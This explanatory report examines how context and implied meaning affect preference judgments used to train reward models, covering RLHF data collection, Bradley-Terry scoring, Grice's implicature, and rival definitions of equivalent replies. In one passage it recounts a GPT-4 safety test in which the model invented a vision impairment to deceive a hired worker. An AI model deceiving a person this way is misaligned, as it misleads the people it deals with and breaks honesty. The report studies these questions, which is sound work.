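# Context and Implied Meaning in Preference Judgments of AI Replies

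## What a judge of chatbot replies sees and what is scored

Chatbots are language models that answer people in conversation. Their developers first train them to predict text, then adjust them using preference judgments. In each judgment, a person reads a user's message (the prompt) and two candidate replies, then picks the better reply. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

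The score seems to measure how good the reply is, but "the reply" can mean either a sequence of words or those words as the chatbot used them at one point in one conversation. The same words may give one user true and useful information and lead another to believe something false. This distinction matters for building reward models because it affects which replies should receive the same score.

### Collecting a judgment

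*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an early and influential version of the procedure. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any task they liked. At each of the model's turns, they saw two replies and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation went on from there. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred it, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. They left the meaning of "helpful" largely to the workers' intuition.

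In that arrangement the judge is also the user and knows what the question was for, but often the judge is someone else. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI work behind the InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took most of their prompts from customers and gave them to about 40 contractors. The contractors had to infer what the customer wanted, and to skip a prompt if that was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the contractors' reading could differ from what the customer had in mind. For a while they also asked the contractors whether an output was potentially harmful. They dropped the question because the contractors couldn't see how customers would use the output and had to speculate too much about it.

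More recent collections use the same format. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed professional annotators a conversation of three to five turns on the left of the screen and two replies on the right. Below the replies, annotators could choose the first, the second or neither. Each case is a triple (c, r<sup>A</sup>, r<sup>B</sup>) of the conversation and the two replies. A judgment took just under a minute on average.

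For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40,476 comparisons of two replies, each judged by three to five people on a scale running from "much better" for one reply to "much better" for the other. The conversation before the replies averaged 2,638 characters, compared with 1,695 for a reply. Wang and colleagues told the judges to rate only the final reply, but in light of that conversation. Under their guidelines for rating wordiness, one of two equally long replies can count as verbose and the other as succinct, depending on what the prompt asked. They then kept the three verdicts that agreed best and dropped any comparison on which even those three were far apart, which they took as a sign that the task was too subjective or that someone had missed something. This filter would also remove cases in which judges understood the same words differently.

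The instructions also vary. Wang and colleagues supplied a long rubric with correctness near the top. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 people in five countries ranked replies by their own preferences, values and interests. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge is a language model that receives one prompt and two outputs and must predict which output a human user would prefer.

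Judges may not take in everything on the screen. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred all the text in 1,000 comparisons, so that 300 participants had to uncover it with the mouse as they read. Participants went back to the prompt in 26.1% of cases and to the reply they eventually chose in 38.4%. The lower rate for the prompt is weak evidence that they neglected it, since a short question is easy to remember after one reading, but it does suggest that much of their comparing was between the two replies.

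Judges are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own comparisons three days later, with their earlier answers hidden, and chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. The sample is small, but the contractors hired by Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another at a similar rate, about 73%. A rule that names a certain winner for every pair could not fit data like these, which is one reason reward models predict probabilities instead.

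### From choices to scores

The standard way of turning choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength and that the stronger of two items wins more often, though not always. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the form that reward models use. Write x for the prompt (with any earlier conversation), y₁ and y₂ for the two replies, and r(x, y) for the score of reply y after prompt x. Then

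P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

The chance that a judge picks the first reply depends only on how far its score exceeds the other reply's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. It rises to about 73% if the first reply leads by one point and about 88% if it leads by two.

Engineers build the reward model by replacing a language model's next-word predictor with a small layer that outputs one number. For each of the two replies, they feed in the prompt and the reply as one text and read off the score at its end. They then compute the probability that the formula assigns to the judge's actual choice, and adjust the model to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability. This penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the chosen reply a 90% chance and 2.3 if it gave it a 10% chance, so the model learns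 mostly from its confident mistakes. After these adjustments are repeated over the whole dataset, the differences between scores reproduce the judges' choice rates.

The gaps between reward model scores can predict people's choices rather well. Bai and colleagues compared these gaps with the choices people made in conversations held back from training. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data closely matched the formula that converts a score gap into the predicted probability that a person prefers one reply, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

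However, the scores have a narrower meaning than their form suggests. Lambert points out that the chosen reply is often not correct, only preferred to the alternative on the screen. And because the formula uses only differences between replies to the same prompt, it does not determine how scores compare across prompts. Lambert raises a deeper objection to the hidden strength itself in *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course, arguing that human preferences meet almost none of the conditions under which a single number can represent them: they drift, combine several kinds of merit, and change with context and framing. Including x in r(x, y) answers the objection about context, but only for context that somebody has written into x.

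### One reply after two prompts

A constructed example will serve from here on. A chatbot produces this reply:

"Many people take ibuprofen with food."

In prompt A, a user asks how to avoid an upset stomach when taking ibuprofen. In prompt B, a user mentions having weak kidneys and asks whether ibuprofen is all right.

After prompt A, the reply is good advice, if a little terse. *How does ibuprofen work?*, a patient page from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), recommends taking the tablets with a meal to avoid upsetting the stomach. After prompt B, the same reply is dangerous. Its statement about what many people do is still true, but it doesn't mention kidneys, and a user who has just asked whether the drug is all right will read it as a yes and advice about meals. Another NHS patient page, *About ibuprofen for adults*, lists kidney problems among the drug's possible serious side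 effects, most of which are rare.

Four terms describe the parts of this example. The reply string is the sequence of six words, which is identical in both cases. The context is the prompt, the earlier conversation, and whatever is known about the user and the setting. An utterance is a reply string used in a particular context, so the example contains one string and two utterances. An implicature is something that a reply conveys without stating it and that the reader infers from the words and context together. After prompt A, the implicature is roughly "food will help your stomach"; after prompt B, it is "ibuprofen is all right for you".

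Suppose the chatbot could also reply, "Ask a doctor or pharmacist before you take ibuprofen." Suppose too, with invented numbers, that a reward model gives the food reply 2.0 and this rival 0.5 after prompt A, but −1.0 and 1.5 after prompt B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge would pick the food reply about 82% of the time after A and about 8% after B. The formula allows this reversal because the score depends on both the prompt and the reply. Experiments would have to show whether real judges and reward models behave this way.

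### Change of meaning and change of value

A reply's score can also drop in this way while its meaning stays the same. In a second constructed case, two users ask in identical words how much flour goes into a batch of pancakes, and both get the reply "Use 200 grams." One owns a kitchen scale. The other has only measuring cups, a fact that is in the user's profile but hasn't come up in the conversation. Both users understand the same instruction, but it is less useful to the one without a scale, and a judge who knew about the cups would prefer a reply in cups.

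The ibuprofen case is a change of meaning because the new context alters what the reply conveys. In the pancake case, the reply conveys the same thing but serves the new user better or worse, which is a change of value. A rough way to tell the two apart is to ask a reader to paraphrase what the user would understand from the reply. The meaning has changed if the paraphrase changes with the context, and the value has changed if the paraphrase stays the same and only the preference changes.

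Differences in what users need can't always be clearly separated from differences in what a reply conveys. If the second cook had written "I don't own a scale, how much flour do I need?", the answer "Use 200 grams" might suggest that the flour has to be weighed, so the cook's different needs would also change what the reply conveys. Both can also differ at once, as with the user with weak kidneys, who receives a different message and could be harmed more by a bad one.

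A preference judgment alone cannot separate the two, because a lower score looks the same whatever caused it. The usual mathematics does not separate them either. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, treat a prompt as a partial description of what the user intends. In their model, the judge infers an intent i from the prompt and then chooses according to u(i, y), a number for each combination of intent and reply string. They observe that the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and the best answer to a technical question on the user's education. These appear to be changes of value. But u maps intent and string directly to a number, with no step for what the string conveys to that user, so the ibuprofen case and the pancake case would enter the formula in the same way.

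This report introduces the distinction between change of meaning and change of value as an analytical tool; it does not come from research on reward models. For every study discussed below, the report asks whether the new context changed what the reply conveyed or only its value to the user. A study that measured only preferences can show that context affects judgments, but not that implied meaning is the reason.

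### Strings or strings in context

Deserving the same score can be treated mathematically as an equivalence relation, which is a way of counting things as the same for some purpose. It must meet three conditions: everything is equivalent to itself; if a is equivalent to b, then b is equivalent to a; and if a is equivalent to b and b to c, then a is equivalent to c. "Born in the same month" meets all three, and it sorts people into twelve groups, called equivalence classes, with each person in exactly one. "About the same height" fails the third condition because small differences between people can add up to a large one. A judge's verdict that two replies are "about the same" may fail for the same reason, so one cannot simply sort replies into classes by grouping those that tie.

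A reward equivalence class is a set of replies that a reward model should score alike. These classes are easy to confuse with those in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which group reward functions. Two reward functions belong to the same class in that paper if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and therefore predict the same choices. This grouping does not determine which replies should be scored alike.

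How replies are classed depends on whether the members of a class are reply strings or strings in context. If they are reply strings, the sentence about ibuprofen and food always belongs to the same class, and a reward model should score it the same after prompt A and after prompt B. If they are strings in context, the two utterances are separate items that can belong to different classes. After A, the sentence might belong with "Food helps to keep ibuprofen from upsetting your stomach". After B, it might be closer to "Ibuprofen should be fine for you", though the two share almost no words.

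The example clearly favours classifying strings in context. But no two conversations are exactly alike, and if every difference between contexts counted, each utterance would form its own class and the reward model would have nothing to treat alike. We therefore need a rule for which differences count, and there are several rival proposals. Grouping utterances by conveyed meaning alone is not enough, because it would put the two pancake utterances in one class although a well-informed judge would score them differently. It remains open whether the members of a class should be strings or strings in context and, if the latter, what two contexts must share before a reward model should score the replies in them alike.

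## How the same words come to convey different things

Understanding how context affects what a reply conveys helps in deciding which contexts a reward model should treat alike. Most work on this starts from lectures that the British philosopher Paul Grice gave at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) separates what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker implies, for which he coined the word "implicature".

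### Grice's account

Grice observed that people in conversation usually share some purpose, even if only a loose one. He proposed a cooperative principle, which says that speakers should contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the conversation. He set out the principle in more detail in four groups of maxims.

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more (Grice had doubts about the "no more").
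- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Speakers often break these maxims. The theory needs only that hearers expect speakers to keep them, much as someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four. When the words alone would fall short of a maxim, the hearer looks for a further thought that would put the speaker back in line. If p is what the speaker said and q is the implicature, the hearer's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

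1. The speaker said p and gives no sign of having stopped cooperating.
2. Saying p would not be cooperative unless the speaker thought q.
3. The speaker knows that the hearer can see this, and has done nothing to block the thought.
4. So the speaker wants the hearer to think q, or is at least willing to let it happen.

In Grice's example of the recommendation letter, a teacher writes on behalf of a pupil who has applied for a job in philosophy. The teacher writes only that the pupil's English is excellent and that he attends tutorials regularly. The reader knows that the teacher could say more, since the man is his pupil, and that the teacher knows more is wanted. If the teacher didn't want to help, he need not have written at all. The reader therefore infers that the teacher thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy but would rather not put that in writing. If a language school had asked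 whether the same man could follow classes in English and would turn up, the same letter would have been a warm recommendation.

Grice says that a hearer who reasons this way needs the conventional meaning of the words, what they refer to, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties have all of this. The text of a reply provides only the conventional meaning of its words.

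The letter works because the reader can see that the teacher is breaking the maxim of Quantity. The ibuprofen reply after prompt B, where the user has mentioned weak kidneys, is closer to another of Grice's cases, in which a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. No maxim appears to be broken, and the driver assumes that the garage may well be open, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. The user can similarly infer that ibuprofen is safe for them, because advice about meals would be pointless if they couldn't take the drug. If the chatbot in fact ignored the kidney problem, it broke the maxim of Quantity without any visible sign, and Grice noted that speakers who break a maxim quietly are liable to mislead.

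A warier user might reach a different conclusion. In one of Grice's examples, a speaker asks where a friend lives, hears only "Somewhere in the South of France", and infers that the other person doesn't know the town. A reply about meals could likewise suggest that the chatbot knows nothing about kidneys. Grice took the implicature to be an open-ended "this or that or the other" when several suppositions could each explain the remark. A judge may therefore find more than one reasonable paraphrase of what a reply conveys.

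### Changing the question, changing the wording

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb, "Are you going to Paul's party?" and she answers, "I have to work," which conveys that she isn't going. If he had asked what she was going to do today, the same answer would have conveyed only that she was going to work. The entry adds that if Barb does have to work but also knows that she is going to the party, she has misled Alan without lying to him. The food reply after prompt B is also misleading but true, so a judge who checks only whether it is true will find nothing wrong with it.

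Some implicatures depend more on the words than on the context. "Some athletes smoke" normally suggests that not all of them do, whoever says it and whatever came before. Grice called these implicatures generalised, and called those that depend on the particular occasion, like Barb's, particularised. A reward model given only the reply might learn generalised implicatures, since they are part of how the words are usually understood. Both implicatures of the food reply are particularised, so the model would also need the prompt to detect them.

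Even generalised implicatures have a property called cancellability. A speaker can withdraw one without contradiction ("Some athletes smoke; indeed, all do"), or the situation can rule it out. Barb could have cancelled hers by saying, "I have to work, but I'll come along afterwards." *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs 271 implicatures with cancellations, and people readily changed their reading after the cancellation. A short addition would cancel the implicature in the food reply: "Many people take ibuprofen with food, but with weak kidneys you should ask a doctor first." The original six words are unchanged and still true, but they no longer imply permission.

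Grice's other property, non-detachability, concerns what happens when the wording changes but the context doesn't. If the hearer's reasoning depends only on what the speaker said and not on how they phrased it, a paraphrase will carry the same implicature. "I've got a shift tonight" turns down the party about as well as "I have to work". After prompt B, "Ibuprofen is often taken at mealtimes" is as misleading as the original. Grice's theory therefore gives some support to scoring paraphrases alike within one context, at least so far as the score depends on what they convey.

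Implicatures that depend on the maxim of Manner are the exception. Grice imagines a reviewer who, instead of writing that Miss X sang "Home sweet home", writes that she "produced a series of sounds" closely matching its score. The reader asks why the reviewer chose such a laborious phrase over "sang", and concludes that the singing was dreadful. This inference depends on the wording, so replacing the phrase with "sang" would remove the implicature, even though the review would describe nearly the same event. A reward model that learned to ignore all differences of phrasing would fail to detect the insult.

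### A calculation for the ibuprofen reply

Grice's steps do not say how strongly a hearer should believe an implicature. The Rational Speech Acts framework gives a number. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, describe a listener who assumes that the speaker chooses words in order to inform, and who reasons backwards from the words to the state of the world. For a speaker who knows the true state s, the model has three parts:

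L₀(s | w) is the probability that a literal listener assigns to state s after hearing the words w. The listener rules out every state in which the words are false and divides belief evenly among the rest.

S(w | s) ∝ L₀(s | w)<sup>α</sup> = the chance that the speaker chooses w when s is true.

The actual listener's belief is L(s | w) ∝ S(w | s) × P(s), which combines the prior belief P(s) with how the speaker chooses words, S(w | s).

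The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so one computes the quantity for each option and rescales the results to add up to 1. The exponent α is the speaker's rationality. Schwarz explains in *RSA models of scalar implicature* that a speaker with infinite α always picks the most useful words, while one with an α of zero picks at random.

In prompt B, ibuprofen is either safe or unsafe for this user. The user gives each state a prior of 0.5, and α is 1. The reply about food is true in both states. Suppose first that the chatbot's only other possible reply is "No", which is true only if the drug is unsafe.

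A literal listener who hears the food reply learns nothing and stays at 0.5 for each state. One who hears "No" is certain that the drug is unsafe. If the drug is safe, the chatbot gives the food reply with probability 1, since it can't say "No". If the drug is unsafe, the food reply has a weight of 0.5 and "No" has a weight of 1, so the chatbot gives the food reply with probability 0.5/1.5, or 1/3. From the food reply, the user therefore infers that the drug is safe with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. The reply is equally true in both states, but it shifts the odds of "safe" from even to three to one because the chatbot did not say "No".

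Now suppose the chatbot can also answer "Yes", which is true only if the drug is safe. It then has a direct alternative to the food reply in the safe state, just as it has "No" in the unsafe state. The food reply now has a probability of 1/3 in each state. Because it is equally evasive in both, its evasiveness gives no evidence about whether the drug is safe, and the belief in "safe" drops back to 0.5.

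In the final case, both options remain, but the user believes the chatbot is especially likely to warn people and so doubles the weight on "No" in the unsafe state. The weights in that state are then 0.5 for the food reply and 2 for "No", so the food reply has a probability of 0.5/2.5 = 1/5. The user's belief in "safe" becomes (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/5) = 0.625.

| What the user assumes about the chatbot | Chance of the food reply if safe | Chance of the food reply if unsafe | Belief in "safe" after the food reply |
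|---|---|---|---|
| It could have said "No" | 1 | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| It could have said "No" or "Yes" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| The same, with double weight on "No" if unsafe | 1/3 | 1/5 | 0.625 |
| It could have said "No", but there is only an even chance that it knows the answer | 1 | 2/3 | 0.6 |

The last row adds doubt about whether the chatbot knows the answer. A chatbot that doesn't know whether the drug is safe can't truthfully say "No", so it gives the food reply whether or not the drug is safe. If the user thinks there is an even chance that the chatbot doesn't know, the food reply has a probability of 2/3 when the drug is unsafe, and most of the reassurance disappears.

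Every row concerns the same six-word reply to the same prompt. The user's belief changes with their view of what else the chatbot might have said and what sort of speaker it is. The third row has an awkward consequence for developers, which is that the more a chatbot is known for giving warnings, the more a missing warning reassures users. That row can also be interpreted through Grice's maxim of Relation, since tips about meals would be an odd thing to offer someone who shouldn't take the drug. One way to model this is to halve the weight on the food reply in the unsafe state, which gives the same 0.625.

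The calculation gives a different result after prompt A, because there the user asks only about an upset stomach. Schwarz shows how the question matters with the sentence "We have apple juice". As an answer to "What kind of juice do you have?", it suggests that there is no orange juice, but as an answer to "Do you have apple juice?", it doesn't. He derives this by assuming that the speaker aims to inform the hearer only about the question asked. After prompt A, a chatbot with that aim would be as likely to give the food reply to a user with weak kidneys as to one with healthy kidneys, so the reply would not change beliefs about kidney safety.

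The exact figures deserve little weight. With α at 3.4, the value that best fitted Goodman and Stuhlmüller's data, the first row would give about 0.92 instead of 0.75. Schwarz finds it dubious to fit α to people's behaviour, because doing so seems to require an independent measure of how much they care about each outcome. The model also doesn't show that a user with weak kidneys would take the reply as a yes, and on the assumptions in the second row, the user would learn nothing from it.

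### Do people read this way?

Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested whether listeners take account of what a speaker knows. They recruited 50 people online and gave each three short scenarios. In one, Laura receives three letters at a company whose letters almost always contain cheques. She says on the phone how many she has looked at, and then that some of the letters have cheques inside. Participants divided $100 in bets among zero, one, two and three letters with cheques. For each participant, the speaker had looked at one object in one scenario, two in another, and all three in the third.

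When the speaker had looked at all three letters, participants bet much more on two than on three, consistent with the usual reading of "some" as "not all". When the speaker had looked at only one or two, bets on two did not significantly exceed bets on three. Trott reports in *Does GPT-3 read between the lines?* that when the speaker had opened one letter, people spread their bets almost evenly over one, two and three, leaning slightly towards three.

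These comparisons use only 105 of the 150 trials. The researchers set aside the rest because the participant's view of what Laura knew did not clearly match the scenario. Some participants suspected that she knew more than she had said, perhaps from another source, and after she had looked at two letters they still bet an average of about $35 on her knowing the exact number. When the researchers put every trial back and let the model use each participant's own view of Laura's knowledge, its predictions still correlated with the average bets at 0.95.

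A second experiment, with 50 participants, used number words instead of "some" and found a finer pattern. When Laura had looked at two of the three letters and said that one had a cheque, people bet against three letters having cheques but not against two. This makes sense if she knows what was in the two letters she opened but not in the third. A fixed rule that "one" means "exactly one" would have led people to bet against two as well.

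This is direct evidence of a change in meaning, in the sense used earlier. Participants reported what they now believed about the letters rather than how much they liked Laura's remark, so a change in the remark's usefulness cannot explain the result. For the same reason, the experiment does not show whether a preference judge would score the remark differently.

What a reply implies also depends on the question before it. In *Expectations in implicatures*, a 2026 conference abstract, Ginige Batlle and Rohde collected 840 responses from 35 people, who read two-line dialogues in which the reply stayed the same and the question varied. In one, Manu says of Toby's house, "It's small." If Jeanne has just asked whether the house is tiny, Manu seems to be stopping short of agreeing. In the other version, she has asked only whether he has been there. Another set tested implicatures that depend on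 odd wording, which fall under Grice's maxim of Manner. Ethan says John's haircut looks as if someone had gone at his head with electric cutting tools, in reply to either a question about whether the haircut is any good or a general request for news. People drew the implicature more often when the question had brought the relevant alternative to mind. The shift was similar in size for both kinds of implicature, so those that depend on odd wording depend on the question as well.

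Other studies keep the words the same and change who says them. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews experiments in which readers judged pointless understatements, such as "some people have noses with two nostrils", more sensible when they believed a non-native speaker had written them. A listener told to pick up the tall cup ordinarily expects a short one nearby, but this expectation faded after a speaker had repeatedly described objects badly, even though listeners had been told nothing about the speaker beforehand. In *Beliefs About the Speaker’s Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, participants drew weaker inferences from the same messages when they thought a child had sent them. The effect was smaller but still present in a second experiment, which removed a stray mention of an alien from the instructions.

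Trust may work in the same way. Four days before the 2024 election, Gotzner (2026), in *Does It Matter What Is Said and Who Said It?*, showed 120 American voters identical statements attributed to either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The voters decided what each statement implied, such as whether "likely" meant "likely but not certain". On average, they accepted such readings 14 percentage points more often from their own party's candidate. Gotzner could not tell whether voters missed the other candidate's implicatures or noticed and rejected them. The difference matters for judging AI replies, because a user who notices an implied reassurance and rejects it has understood the same thing as one who believes it.

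### Readers who draw different conclusions

In all these experiments, people differed widely in ways the averages don't show. Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, measured these differences with a game that uses no sentences. A participant sees three coloured shapes and a message, which is a symbol for one colour or one shape, and must guess which of the three the sender meant. For example, the three might be a red square, a red triangle and a blue circle, and the message might be the symbol for red. If the sender had a symbol for a triangle but none for a square, red probably means the square, because the sender could have used the triangle symbol for the triangle. Harder rounds required the participant to think about how the sender expects a listener to react.

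A literal-minded player would guess between the two red shapes and be right half the time. The average player chose the intended shape in 72% of the easier rounds and 62% of the harder ones. Mayn and Demberg sorted 254 participants by their results into 86 who read the messages mostly literally, 67 who managed only the easier inference and 101 who managed both. The boundaries between the groups are blurred, and some people in each group were probably lucky or unlucky. People who scored higher on tests of logical reasoning and of judging what other people are thinking drew more of the inferences. The researchers found no evidence that working memory mattered.

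People also vary in how they interpret ordinary language, though someone who reads literally in a game with coloured shapes may be quick to take a hint in conversation. Lombardi and Lenci (2026), in *Conversational Implicatures through the Lens of LLMs*, describe human readings of implicatures as highly variable and criticise studies that assume one correct interpretation. Sometimes readers differ over the meaning of the words themselves. *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication* (2025) reports that British and American readers understand the same intensifying words differently. The difference persisted when a narrator made the statement and there was no listener to be polite to, so politeness alone does not explain it.

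If readers differ this much, even a complete description of the conversation may not give the reply a single meaning. After prompt B, one careful judge may read the food reply as a true but unhelpful remark while another reads it as a dangerous reassurance, and a user might read it either way.

### If the chatbot means nothing

Grice wrote about speakers who have thoughts. On his definition, someone who implicates q must think that the hearer can work it out, and in the last step the hearer attributes an intention, or at least a willingness, to the speaker. If a chatbot has neither thoughts nor intentions, it seems to follow that it implicates nothing. The user who took the food reply as a yes would have made a mistake, and one might ask why the reply should lose points for it.

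This objection draws on a substantial literature, most of it about assertion rather than implicature. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) finds that general discussions of language models tend to focus on why they cannot perform genuine speech acts, the things people do by speaking, such as stating or promising. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the reasons on both sides. Ants whose tracks happened to spell out a sentence about the capital of Chad would have asserted nothing, because they did not intend to produce speech. On Grice's theory of meaning, an asserter must intend the hearer to form a belief, to recognise that intention, and to form the belief partly because of that recognition. It is doubtful that chatbots have such intentions.

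Williams and Bayne take another argument, which does not depend on a theory of intentions, from the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn. Asserting something puts the speaker's credibility at risk, and a chatbot has no interests that a loss of credibility could harm. Butlin and Viebahn compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a complaint button. The thermometer responds to criticism, but nobody would say it asserts the temperature.

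On the other side, chatbots exist in their present form partly because their output is informative. When a user challenges what they have written, they also defend it, give reasons and withdraw errors, as people who assert things should. One compromise treats the chatbot as a messenger for somebody else, like a child whose father has sent her to buy flour. Williams and Bayne reply that a chatbot, unlike the child, usually has no obvious person it speaks for. They settle on "proto-assertion", an intermediate category modelled on how children come to assert things.

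Some philosophers would grant that a chatbot can have something like intentions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points to a safety test of OpenAI's GPT-4 in which a hired worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. That looks analogous to an intention to deceive, at least in a limited sense.

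Others argue that words can have meaning without any such intention. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, hold that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" has its ordinary meaning and is true when a chatbot produces it, and they leave aside whether the chatbot means anything by it. They observe that common complaints, such as that a chatbot invented a quotation or flattered a user, presuppose that chatbots' sentences mean something. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise concludes that the outputs may be meaningful with or without communicative intentions behind them, though it allows that intentions may help determine what words like "this" and "that" refer to.

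This defence accounts only for the literal meaning of the food reply, a harmless truth about what many people do. The problem in the ibuprofen case is what the reply implies without stating, and Grice's theory did seem to require a speaker for implied meaning.

A preference judgment doesn't require the chatbot to have implicated anything in Grice's full sense. In the Rational Speech Acts equations, S(w | s) is the listener's theory of how the speaker chooses words, and no term stands for the speaker's actual state of mind. If the user assumes a cooperative and informed adviser, the user's belief that ibuprofen is safe rises to 0.75 under the first set of assumptions, whether or not such an adviser exists. The user may then take the tablets. A judge rating how helpful or harmful the reply is therefore has reason to count that belief, even if the chatbot intended nothing. For the same reason,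 the earlier definition of implicature refers to what a reader infers, not to what the chatbot had in mind.

The user's inference is sometimes reasonable. A smoke alarm has no intentions, but its silence is good evidence that there is no smoke if it usually sounds when there is. Similarly, if training has made a chatbot warn most users for whom a drug is dangerous, the absence of a warning is evidence that the drug is safe for the user. That evidence is misleading when the drug is dangerous for the user and the chatbot fails to warn them.

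Part of the objection still holds. Users who thought a chatbot just strings likely words together, regardless of whether the drug was safe for them, would have no reason to infer anything from a missing "No", and their belief in "safe" would stay at 0.5. The experiments with children, foreigners and careless speakers suggest that people do adjust their inferences to what they think of the speaker, but the speakers in those experiments were supposed to be human. Stone and Stojnić recall that people who used ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that merely rearranged their sentences into questions, felt they were talking to a sympathetic listener. This suggests that many users will presume too much of a chatbot rather than too little. A judge who knows how the software works may presume less, and so may see no reassurance in a reply that a worried user would act on.

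## Rival definitions of equivalent replies

If what a reply conveys depends on the conversation and the reader, developers who want a reward model to score equivalent replies alike must decide what "equivalent" means. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have defined it in several ways, mostly for other purposes. Five definitions cover the main options: same string, mutual entailment, mutual entailment given the question, information equivalence, and same conveyed meaning. Some are finer than others, meaning that any two replies that match under the finer definition also match under the coarser one, but not always the reverse.

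### Same words and same truth

One definition counts two replies as equivalent if they are the same string, meaning the same words in the same order. This gives the right result when a judge sees two identical replies to one prompt, since nothing could justify preferring either. But it treats "Many people take ibuprofen with food" and "Lots of people take ibuprofen with food" as different, though hardly anyone would want to score them differently. It also treats the food reply as equivalent whether it answers the user with an upset stomach (prompt A) or the user with weak kidneys (prompt B).

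Mutual entailment defines equivalence by truth instead of wording. One sentence entails another if the first can't be true while the second is false, and two sentences are equivalent if each entails the other. "The capital of France is Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" pass this test. "Paris" alone does not, because a single word states nothing that could be true or false. Instructions such as "Use 200 grams" aren't true or false either, and much of what chatbots write is instructions, questions and suggestions.

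Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, handled one-word answers by considering them together with the question. They wanted to measure how unsure a language model is of its answer. A standard measure is entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability and rises as more answers share it. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 0.94. But the first two name the same city, and merging them into one answer with a probability of 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects how sure the model is. Kuhn and colleagues call the entropy of the merged answers semantic entropy.

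To decide whether to merge two answers, Kuhn and colleagues put the question in front of each and gave both question-answer pairs to a classifier, a smaller language model that predicts whether one text entails another. They merged the answers only if the classifier found entailment in both directions. Given the question, "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris", so both go into one class. When they checked the classifier against 300 answers labelled by hand, it was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

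This definition requires the prompt as well as the text of the reply. "Paris" states one fact in answer to a question about the French capital and a different fact in answer to a question about where Chopin died. Kuhn and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, but their definition extends naturally to different questions if each reply is considered together with its prompt.

In practice, classifiers apply the definition imperfectly. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested a classifier on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris". The average similarity was only 0.29. A general-purpose measure of resemblance had the opposite problem, averaging 0.91 for pairs of answers that differed only in the key fact. *Estimating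 Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared the classes produced by two entailment methods with those of a human rater. Agreement scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.89, where 1 is a perfect match.

Kuhn and colleagues' method also has a logical gap. They compared each new answer with only one member of each existing class, reasoning that sameness of meaning is transitive, but a classifier's judgments may not be. It may match a with b and b with c but not a with c, in which case the classes depend on the order in which the answers are processed.

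Other failures come from the definition itself. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives the example of two correct descriptions of mammals, one of which adds "like humans and dogs". The shorter description doesn't entail the longer one, because it lacks that detail. Hoche and colleagues avoid separating such answers by assuming that all correct answers to a question belong to one class. They trained a model on that assumption, and comparing answers with this model improved the uncertainty estimates in 120 of 126 tests. The assumption is reasonable for trivia questions with one right answer. It would work badly for a reward model, because "a dog" and "a whale" would count as the same reply to a request for a mammal, and a correct answer with an insult attached might count as equivalent to the correct answer alone.

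### What a choice of wording gives away

Even a perfect test of entailment would not measure what a listener learns from the speaker's choice of words. A glass that is half full is also half empty, so the two descriptions entail each other whatever the question. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argued that such alternative descriptions, which psychologists call frames, can still give a listener different information. They define two frames as information equivalent if a listener can draw no inference relevant to a decision from the speaker's choice between them.

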